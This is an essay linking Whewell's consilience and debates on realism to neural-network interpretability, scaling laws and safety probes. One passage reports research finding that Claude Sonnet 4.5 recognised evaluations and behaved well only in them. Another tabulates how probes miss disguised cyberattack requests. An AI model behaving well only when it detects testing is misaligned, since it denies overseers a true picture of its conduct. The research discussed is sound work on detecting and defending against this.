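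A hypothesis has much stronger support when it also explains facts of a different kind, which its author did not have in mind. Whewell called this the consilience, or jumping together, of inductions. On his account, Newton inferred gravity between all bodies from the way the Sun, Moon and planets disturb one another's motions. Gravity also explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis which had seemed unrelated to those disturbances. In optics, Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the colours of thin plates, then from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and got nearly the same answer. Whewell compared such cases to two people who decipher different inscriptions in an unknown script and arrive at the same alphabet.

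The agreement counts only if nobody has adjusted the hypothesis to produce it. Whewell therefore also looked at what happens to a theory as it grows. The theory of gravitation explained the tides, the shape of the Earth and precession without any new kind of assumption. The particle theory of light needed a new assumption for almost every new phenomenon: "fits" for thin plates, complicated attractions and repulsions for diffraction, "sides" for polarisation, and special forces in crystals for double refraction. Whewell described it as a machine whose parts "hold together only while he presses them". Defenders of phlogiston likewise had to suppose that it made things lighter when chemists began to weigh their materials.

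Whewell claimed that no theory supported by consilience had ever turned out to be false. He said that false theories that lasted a long time had explained only one class of facts. His example was epicycles, which gave the directions of the heavenly bodies well for two thousand years but failed when astronomers also considered their distances.

The failure is clearest with the Moon. Ptolemy's model placed the Moon nearly twice as close at some half moons as at some full moons, so it should have looked nearly twice as wide, but it never does. Whewell ruled out adjustment because, with enough circles, one can reproduce almost any repeating motion, including the distances. Epicycles fail his test because the circles that astronomers had fitted to directions did not also give the right distances.

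### Mill's objection

The philosopher John Stuart Mill agreed that science needs hypotheses and that a cause need not be known before someone proposes it. But he denied that a proposed cause must be real because its consequences match the facts. His main reason, which Whewell quotes, is that this condition is "often fulfilled equally well by two conflicting hypotheses". Mill was not impressed by successful predictions either. If light obeys the laws of waves in an elastic fluid in many respects, he did not find it strange that it obeys them in one more.

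Whewell replied that he knew of no such pair of hypotheses for any large and complicated body of facts, and that if one turned up, one hypothesis could be resolved into the other. He challenged anyone to find another explanation of the irregularities in the Moon's motion, or of the coloured fringes of shadows. He also argued by analogy that someone who copies a long series of letters and correctly guesses the last half-dozen while they are still covered must have understood the inscription.

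Mill was not persuaded, because a wrong reading that fits all the visible letters will probably fit the last few too, for instance if someone composed the inscription to have a double meaning. He accepted that the agreement between light and waves was no accident, and that light must follow some of the same laws as waves. But things can share a law without sharing a cause. Gravity, the brightness of a lamp and the heat from a fire all weaken with the square of the distance, and nobody concludes that one mechanism produces all three. He also did not think that failing to imagine an alternative shows that there isn't one.

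He also explained why Newton's argument was safer than the argument for waves. Astronomers already knew that something bends the planets' paths inwards. Only its direction and how it varies with distance were unknown, so Newton could list the possibilities and show that all but one gave the wrong motions. Nobody has such a list when the cause is wholly unknown.

Mill required independent evidence that the cause exists. This sounds close to consilience, and Whewell could say that a second class of effects is independent evidence. They disagree about whether the second class supports the cause itself or only the laws that the cause's supporters say it follows.

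### The luminiferous ether

The wave theory of light is a good test, because Whewell ranked it with gravitation as one of the two great examples of consilience. Physicists of his time supposed that the waves travelled through the luminiferous ether, a medium filling all space. To explain polarisation, they assumed that the vibrations run across the direction of the ray, and this assumption also gave them the law of double refraction, by which some crystals split a ray in two. The theory also predicted that under special conditions a single ray entering a crystal would spread out into a cone, and experiment confirmed this.

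There is no luminiferous ether. The crosswise vibrations were already a difficulty, because they seemed to require a medium that resists changes of shape, as a solid does, yet lets the planets pass through without slowing down. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect that the Earth's motion through the ether should have on the speed of light, and did not find it. Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity did not require an ether, and physicists gradually dropped it. They still use wave equations for light, but the waves are in the electromagnetic field and need no material to carry them.

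Whewell had a possible defence. He had written in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* that a true theory often comes with superfluous parts, such as the picture of heat as a fluid. These can help people grasp a new idea, and the laws remain certain "whatever image we may form to ourselves of their ultimate causes". His 1851 essay also suggests how to recognise a superfluous part. He observed that one could make the particle theory of light fit everything by giving the particles all the properties of waves, but the wave properties would then provide all the explanation.

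The same is true of the ether. Young's two measurements agree on a length that repeats along the ray, and neither calculation depends on what is vibrating. Polarisation and double refraction both indicate that the vibrations are crosswise to the ray. The consilience supported these features, which survived after physicists abandoned the ether.

This defence concedes a good deal, however, because the rewritten rule says that consilience makes the hypothetical *cause* a true one, and the supposed cause here, the ether, was the part that disappeared. Whewell also treated the ether as more than an aid to the imagination. When Mill complained that nobody could see or touch it, Whewell replied that its vibrations can be seen in the fringes of shadows, just as lines of waves near the shore show the movement of the sea. Mill was closer to the truth when he suggested that some third theory might one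 day surpass the wave theory, which he noted didn't explain the absorption of light or its chemical effects. Physicists later explained both by supposing that light gives up its energy in separate amounts.

Whewell's record of no failures therefore holds only if we may decide afterwards which parts of a theory the evidence had supported. A better, weaker rule is that when two classes of facts lead to the same hypothesis, their agreement supports only the parts of it that both require.

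### When should a hypothesis be given up?

Whewell admired how Newton treated his own idea that gravity holds the Moon in its orbit. The idea required the Moon to fall about 16 English feet in a certain time (about 15 of the Paris feet used in the *Principia*), but Newton's first calculation gave 13 English feet. Whewell wrote that someone in love with the theory would have found an excuse, but Newton accepted the result as a disproof and set the matter aside.

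Newton's idea was correct. The usual explanation of the error is that he had started with too small a figure for the size of the Earth, which made the Moon's orbit, measured in Earth radii, too small as well. He returned to the question later with a better figure. Newton could tell from the mismatch that something in the calculation was wrong, but not what. Whewell's best example therefore shows why being ready to resign a hypothesis shouldn't mean giving it up for good at the first disagreement.

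In his essay of 1851, Whewell describes the opposite mistake. When Newton's theory began to succeed, the followers of Descartes kept their vortices and altered them little by little to give Newton's results. In a prize essay of 1730, the Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli explained the oval shape of the orbits by supposing that each planet bobbed towards and away from the Sun as the vortex carried it round, like mercury in a disturbed barometer. By 1734 he had replaced the vortex with a torrent of matter rushing towards the centre from all sides. "Vortex" had come to mean little more than whatever produces a central force. The French Academy, for example, reported that a tourmaline crystal that attracted and repelled things seemed to have a vortex.

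A hypothesis that has changed this much is hard to refute, because its defenders have built it to agree with its rival. Whewell even allowed that Bernoulli's theory and Newton's could both be true, since Bernoulli's offered a cause for the force that Newton's described. Whewell had said he knew of no two conflicting hypotheses that fitted a large body of facts equally well, and Mill objected that he was now describing some. Whewell could answer that nobody ever got the vortices to produce gravitation in full, and that they did not explain precession. But Mill's objection was reasonable for the facts both sides were discussing at the time, because agreement with the planets' motions could not show whether a torrent was pushing them.

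Whewell took a buildup of unconnected additions as the sign that a theory was failing. This is a sensible sign to look for, but it takes time to appear, and it doesn't establish exactly when to give the theory up.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that a clash with the facts should not be enough to make us give up a theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it. Kepler's ellipses may have refuted Descartes's theory of vortices, he writes, but only Newton's theory made people reject it. One reason is that every test relies on other theories. If a radio telescope records planets moving in ways that contradict our theory of gravity, the error may be in our theory of radio waves.

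Lakatos also mentions an idea that was revived after it seemed to have been refuted. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight, about 35.5, seemed to disprove this. A century later chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

Karl Popper wrote that sticking to a theory as long as possible has "considerable significance". Lakatos quotes the remark in a footnote, and people sometimes credit the advice to him. His own proposal was to judge a whole series of theories rather than a single theory at one moment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls a radical revision of Popper's way of separating science from non-science. A research programme is doing well if its changes lead to new predictions, some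 of which succeed, and degenerating if they only catch up with facts that others have found. He wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes. His distinction resembles Whewell's contrast between theories that grow simpler and theories that need constant repair, but Lakatos accepted much more readily that a good theory may have known contradictions for years.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century, with opposite results. Uranus kept straying from the path they had calculated. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 he worked out where that planet should be, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night he looked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell thought such a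 success would be bewildering if Newton's theory were false.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its orbit slowly rotates, and in 1859 he reported that it was rotating 38 seconds of arc per century faster than the known planets could explain. Later measurements made this 43 seconds, roughly a hundredth of a degree. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, said that he had watched a small dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, during eclipses and on days when it was due to cross the Sun, but never confirmed it.

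When Le Verrier proposed them, the two planets met Whewell's first condition about equally well. Each hypothesis kept the law of gravity and added ordinary matter that anyone with a telescope could look for. Searches found Neptune but not Vulcan. The failed searches gave astronomers good reason to stop asserting Vulcan long before they had another explanation, but not equally good reason to abandon the law of gravity, which explained a vast number of other motions. The Moon's irregularities, later traced to a clock error, showed that a stubborn discrepancy could have a cause that had nothing to do with gravity.

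Some astronomers did try changing the law. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that the force might weaken as the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly as its square. Putting n = −2.00000016 in the formula for the turning of an orbit, 360°/√(3 + n), gives an extra tenth of a second of arc per orbit. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, so this adds up to the missing 43 seconds.

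The fit was perfect because Hall had chosen the number to produce it. The Moon provided a separate test. It goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so under Hall's law its orbit should turn by roughly 140 extra seconds of arc in that time. By 1903 Brown's calculations had ruled that out. Hall's law had explained one class of facts and failed on another, as Whewell said of epicycles.

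In his 1860 book, a year after Le Verrier's report on Mercury, Whewell still asked what man of science could suppose that anyone would find exceptions to universal gravitation in the solar system. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's 43 seconds without any number chosen for the purpose. It also predicted how far the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, and astronomers measured a deflection close to that prediction during an eclipse in 1919.

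## The case for reporting only the regularity in a neural network

Le Verrier's figure for the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit needed only a small correction, but astronomers had to abandon his explanation, the planet Vulcan. An astronomer who had reported only the turning would have had very little to retract.

The case for reporting only regularities in neural networks is similar. Other people can check a regularity by repeating the measurement, and can use it to predict new measurements, even if its author makes no claim about what produces it. The best examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy in predicting text to its size and the amount of text it learned from. Nobody knows why these laws hold, but companies use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

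### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the extra loss from having a finite model and finite text, and α and β determine how fast that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow. With Hoffmann's value of α, doubling N removes about a fifth of the extra loss from having a finite model.

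Chinchilla, the model that the team built on the strength of this work, has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The original coefficients give

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/(7×10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4×10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92

which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.92, or about 15%, for the correct token. The calculation involves no attention heads, features or circuits.

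Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the coefficients were wrong. They didn't have the original data, so they worked out the size, training compute (the amount of arithmetic that training takes) and loss of 240 models from the positions and colours of the dots on a chart in the original paper. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that this happened because they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication had made the fit worse still.

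The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and for Chinchilla it gives 1.97. That is less than 3% above the first answer, but the two sets of coefficients lead to very different advice about how to spend a fixed budget. The original ones recommend about 70 tokens per weight, and the refitted ones about 20. Hoffmann's team had in fact used 20, because two other methods of analysis pointed to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed their advice after testing how far it depended on details of the analysis.

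This episode supports reporting only the regularity. Outsiders found the mistake using little more than a published chart and could correct it without settling anything about how the models work inside.

### Where scaling laws hold and where they break

A better test of a law is whether it predicts the losses of models that nobody has trained yet. Marin, an open research project, published a forecast before it trained the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that a law fitted to small models of particle-physics data predicted the losses of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times as much compute,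 to within 0.66%.

These successes depended on choosing a suitable formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the smaller runs, missed by 0.149 on average, while Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018. The best forecast missed by 0.009. It came from a general-purpose program for predicting table entries, which learned corrections to the Chinchilla formula. Someone who wants only accurate predictions has no reason to prefer a simple formula to a program like this, even though the program is much harder to understand.

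Even when the formula is settled, the data may not determine its coefficients. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from earlier work and searched for coefficients that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended these fits to much larger runs, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set and 146 for another. Some of this spread came from imperfect fitting. But in an artificial example, where they could prove that two fits were both within 1% of the best possible, the estimates still differed by a factor of 75. Fit alone could not settle which coefficients to use, just as it could not settle which to use of the seven ways of calculating orbits that Newton knew.

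In small models, the law may not be visible. Before training a model, researchers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one, using models as small as 4 million weights. The law therefore describes the best model that someone can train at each size, and a carelessly trained model will not follow it. Lourie and colleagues warn that even after this tuning, small errors grow when one extrapolates.

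Predicting a model's loss accurately also doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what the model can do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard law for accuracy, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the compute, predicted a score 13 percentage points too low. Small models get almost every problem wrong, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Hints raised the small models' scores above zero, and a law fitted to the hinted scores came within 3 points. Performance on other tasks may be harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

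Researchers can still report scaling laws, but they should also report the range of models behind them, how thoroughly those models were tuned, and which other curves would have fitted the data.

### The search for laws of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want many more laws of this kind. They argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics", is beginning to emerge. They compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. Proposed explanations for scaling laws include the geometry of the training data and the way models pack many features into few dimensions. But nobody can yet reliably calculate the laws' exponents in advance for realistic models and data.

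Researchers have come closer to explaining another of the examples. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step downhill on the loss. Each step's length is the slope times the learning rate, η. The sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When a network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value.

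A simple case shows where 2/η comes from. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is ½sx², where x is the distance from that point and s is the sharpness. The slope is then sx, so one step changes x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If s is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1. Each step then overshoots the lowest point and lands farther away on the other side, so the swings keep growing. In a real network, where the loss is more complicated than this curve, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. No one has yet explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

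Simon and colleagues therefore want to eventually derive the regularities from the rule that changes the weights, much as Newton derived Kepler's area rule from a force towards the Sun. Such a derivation would explain the course of training, but not what any attention head or feature in the finished network does.

They describe mechanistic interpretability, the study of such parts, as "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on compact laws. They consider this natural because it is hard to define mathematically what a feature means. They also admit that their own theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they hope the two fields will support each other as physics and biology do. This somewhat limits the case for regularities. A law for the average loss over billions of tokens can't explain what happens at one of them, such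 as how a model computes whether "aluminum" fits on the line.

### Using a theory without believing all of it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a general restraint about causes in *The Scientific Image* (1980). His view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and being committed to working with it. A physicist can use the theory of electrons every day and remain undecided about whether electrons exist. This view is more cautious than that of Newton, who declined to explain gravity but insisted that it really exists.

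Van Fraassen argued that if two theories agree about everything observable, no observation can favour one over the other. Believing in the unobservable part of a theory therefore adds a way of being wrong without adding any prediction. He thought that a theory's simplicity or explanatory power may be a good reason to use it, but not a reason to believe it. For example, a physicist who had trusted the wave theory's predictions about light but suspended judgement about the luminiferous ether would have had nothing to retract when physicists abandoned the ether.

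Many philosophers reply that it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so well without being at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered by comparing science to natural selection. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the theories still in use have good records, whether or not they are true. This explains why our current theories have succeeded so far, but not why one of them should go on to succeed with a kind of fact that played no part in its selection, which is the sort of success that impressed Whewell.

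Constructive empiricism supports scaling laws less than one might expect. A theory is empirically adequate only if it is right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. A formula that fits every training run so far is inadequate if it is wrong about the next one, so anyone who accepts it still risks being wrong.

Van Fraassen's view also fits mechanistic accounts awkwardly. He counted as observable only what people can perceive without instruments, a limit critics consider arbitrary, and he worried mainly about things beyond it, such as electrons. A mechanistic account of a network only groups steps that researchers can record, so there is no hidden substance to be undecided about. Van Fraassen also argued that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. This argument applies much better, since it is as true of ways to divide up a network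 as of theories of light.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Joshi and colleagues cite van Fraassen among the forerunners of a recent movement called pragmatic interpretability. Its best-known advocate is Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, and was disappointed with the results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a change of approach, and Nanda presented it the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a more distant goal. It tries the simplest methods first, and judges them by whether they succeed at the task.

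The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers took a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the mechanism inside the model, but could still use this effect. However, they admit it is hard to be sure that such a change comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test rather than from a side effect of the intervention.

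Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real deception. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how their proxy might differ from their goal.

Pragmatic interpretability is less restrictive than constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen asked what to believe, while Nanda's team is mostly deciding what to work on. The team does not object to a mechanistic claim that leads to a successful prediction. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and researchers can test this. The team does object to judging ambitious reverse-engineering more leniently than other work.

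### Probes as alarms

A regularity may be enough for detecting misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could check every request instead, but this might double the cost of running the system. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it uses activations that the first model has already computed. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether Gemini uses the information that the probe detects.

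The table compares the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the requests. The figures come from test sets, not live use, although the findings informed the probes that Google deployed.

| Input | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
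| Harmless short questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless long-running conversations about security | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks using known tricks to evade safeguards | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
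| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe matches the language model on short attacks and does better on some other inputs, but does much worse on attacks spread over a conversation or rewritten as stories. If the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model, the combination makes fewer errors than either alone and needs the language model for less than a tenth of requests.

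### When the regularity stops holding

The simple probe's results also illustrate the main objection to stopping at regularities, which is that a fitted regularity contains no information about where it will fail. The probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of those inside very long prompts, and nothing about its performance on short prompts indicated that this would happen.

In this case the reason is easy to find. The simple probe scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of an attack scores +10 and each harmless token scores −1. A 100-token attack alone averages +10, but with 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't hide the attack. Although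 Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of the long attacks.

The engineers could also extend the range of the training data. Another kind of probe missed 88% of the long attacks after training on short prompts, but only 1.3% after training on both short and long ones, which cost 22 times as much. This works for changes the engineers have thought of. Stating the tested range gives little protection against other changes, because attackers look for inputs outside it.

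A defender of regularities can reply that mechanistic claims have often failed in the same way. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that seemed to account for a behaviour on the test prompts but proved brittle when the inputs changed. They also cite cases where a probe read a property accurately, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Nanda's team had predicted that probes built from sparse-autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of input because people could interpret them, but the prediction was mostly false.

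This reply is partly right. Researchers who find a circuit by deleting components on one set of prompts have tested it only on those prompts, and calling it a mechanism doesn't show that it holds for others. But the failures may show only that these accounts were wrong or incomplete, and a correct account might still help. Knowing how the simple probe worked was enough to explain its failure on long prompts and suggest a repair. The probe is a very small mechanism, though, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how Gemini represents an attack. For now, an engineer who wants to know which rewritten attacks a probe will miss has to rewrite some attacks and test the probe on them.

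## The case for asserting a mechanism in a neural network

The case for asserting a mechanism is that researchers can sometimes understand a network itself as well as Google's engineers understood their simple probe, and can test that understanding well enough to justify the claim. The best evidence comes from very small networks that add whole numbers.

### Does a network contain an explanation?

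Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network usually has parts that researchers can describe. A sceptic could doubt this, because training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nothing in that process requires the result to have such parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from generalisation, a network's success on inputs that were not in its training data. Memorised answers don't help with new inputs, so a network that generalises must have picked up some structure in the data. On their "Explanatory View", the internal steps that use this structure are an implicit explanation of the output, and researchers can extract it.

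An explanation of a neural network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, if one child knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 and another works it out by adding eights, an explanation based on adding eights predicts both children's answers but correctly describes only the second child's method.

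Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network, not the search tools or other software around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps, and a falsifiable one could turn out to be wrong. A scaling law doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't trace a process. Even the account of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets it only in part, because the account has a gap at the step where the model works out the line width.

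They say the whole project also depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. This doesn't follow from the Explanatory View. They equate structure with compressibility, but they also point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A network might likewise contain a compact procedure that no human could follow. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on a jumble of faulty rules of thumb. The conjecture therefore needs support from worked examples, along with a standard for judging whether those examples succeed.

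### Checking an explanation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose four axioms for this. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps, and define translations between the network's activations and the algorithm's symbols. Then they require the following, for all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

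- **Component equivalence:** given the network's own activations as its starting point, each step of the algorithm gives the same result as the network's step.
- **Prefix equivalence:** the algorithm also agrees with the network at every stage when it runs from the original input without correction.
- **Component replaceability:** putting one step of the algorithm into the network in place of the network's own step leaves the final output unchanged.
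- **Prefix replaceability:** so does replacing all the steps up to a given point.

The prefix axioms matter because errors can accumulate. If each of five steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 10%. Testing one step at a time would miss this, because each step would be given a correct input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies ten conditions of the form "this or that". It was right 99.76% of the time. They found that the first layer collects the two halves of each condition, and the second in effect tries out different assignments, of which there are only 32. The axioms leave to judgement whether the algorithm is simple enough for a person to understand. They are meant as a minimum and may not always be sufficient.

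### Adding on a circle

Most of this literature returns to an older example, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Neel Nanda, who later turned to pragmatic interpretability, and his colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or order.

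They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. It places them round several circles, each with its own frequency k. On a given circle the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, or 360k/113 degrees. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

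cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c is the correct remainder.

A smaller example is 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2. On the circle with k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, the angle for 2. The table gives the score of each possible answer, first from this circle alone and then with the scores from other circles added.

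| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One circle is enough to find the answer, but extra circles widen the gap between its score and the others. With 113 numbers, the circle with k = 1 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its two neighbours score about −2. Some other wrong answers score higher than −2, but all of them score below 5.

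### How well the account fits

Nanda and colleagues compared this account with the network's outputs, neurons and weights. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores over every pair of inputs and every possible answer. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, accounted for almost all of the weights that turn neuron activations into scores.

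They then changed the network and measured its loss. Someone guessing at random among 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.000000241 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.000000248 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that follow the sine and cosine of w(a+b) | 0.000000055 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.000000119 |
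| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.000000072 |

Removing ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else improved its performance. This is very good evidence that the network relies on what the account describes. The improvement also suggests that the network does some other things the account leaves out, and that these slightly hurt performance.

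Palumbo and colleagues point out that nearly all of this evidence tests one component at a time, and that Nanda's team did not run the algorithm cumulatively as the prefix axioms require. The team did replace the scores altogether with the weighted sum of cosines, computed directly from the inputs, and the loss fell to 0.000000047. This result partly fills the gap, but it checks only the end of the algorithm.

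The account also helped explain why the network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly even though it had learned its method gradually. Nanda's team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right and almost all the others wrong, then after about 10,000 passes through the data it quickly became accurate on the others too. This delayed success is called grokking. Knowing the five frequencies, the team could measure how much earlier versions of the network depended on them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network gradually came to rely on the circles while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised answers.

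Whewell would have valued this, because an account derived from the finished network also explained how the network had developed during training. The case is weaker than his best examples of consilience, since the frequencies used to measure the earlier versions also came from the finished network.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The next question was whether other networks add in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm that Nanda's team had described the Clock, and reported finding it in standard transformers. But when they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the inputs, the network still answered perfectly, and its scores followed a different formula:

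|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

In one such network, they isolated three circles in turn and compared each circle's scores with both formulas. The new formula explained about 99% of the variance each time, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

They called the new algorithm the Pizza because it works inside the circle. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's direction depends on half the sum of the angles, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do approximately without multiplication because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

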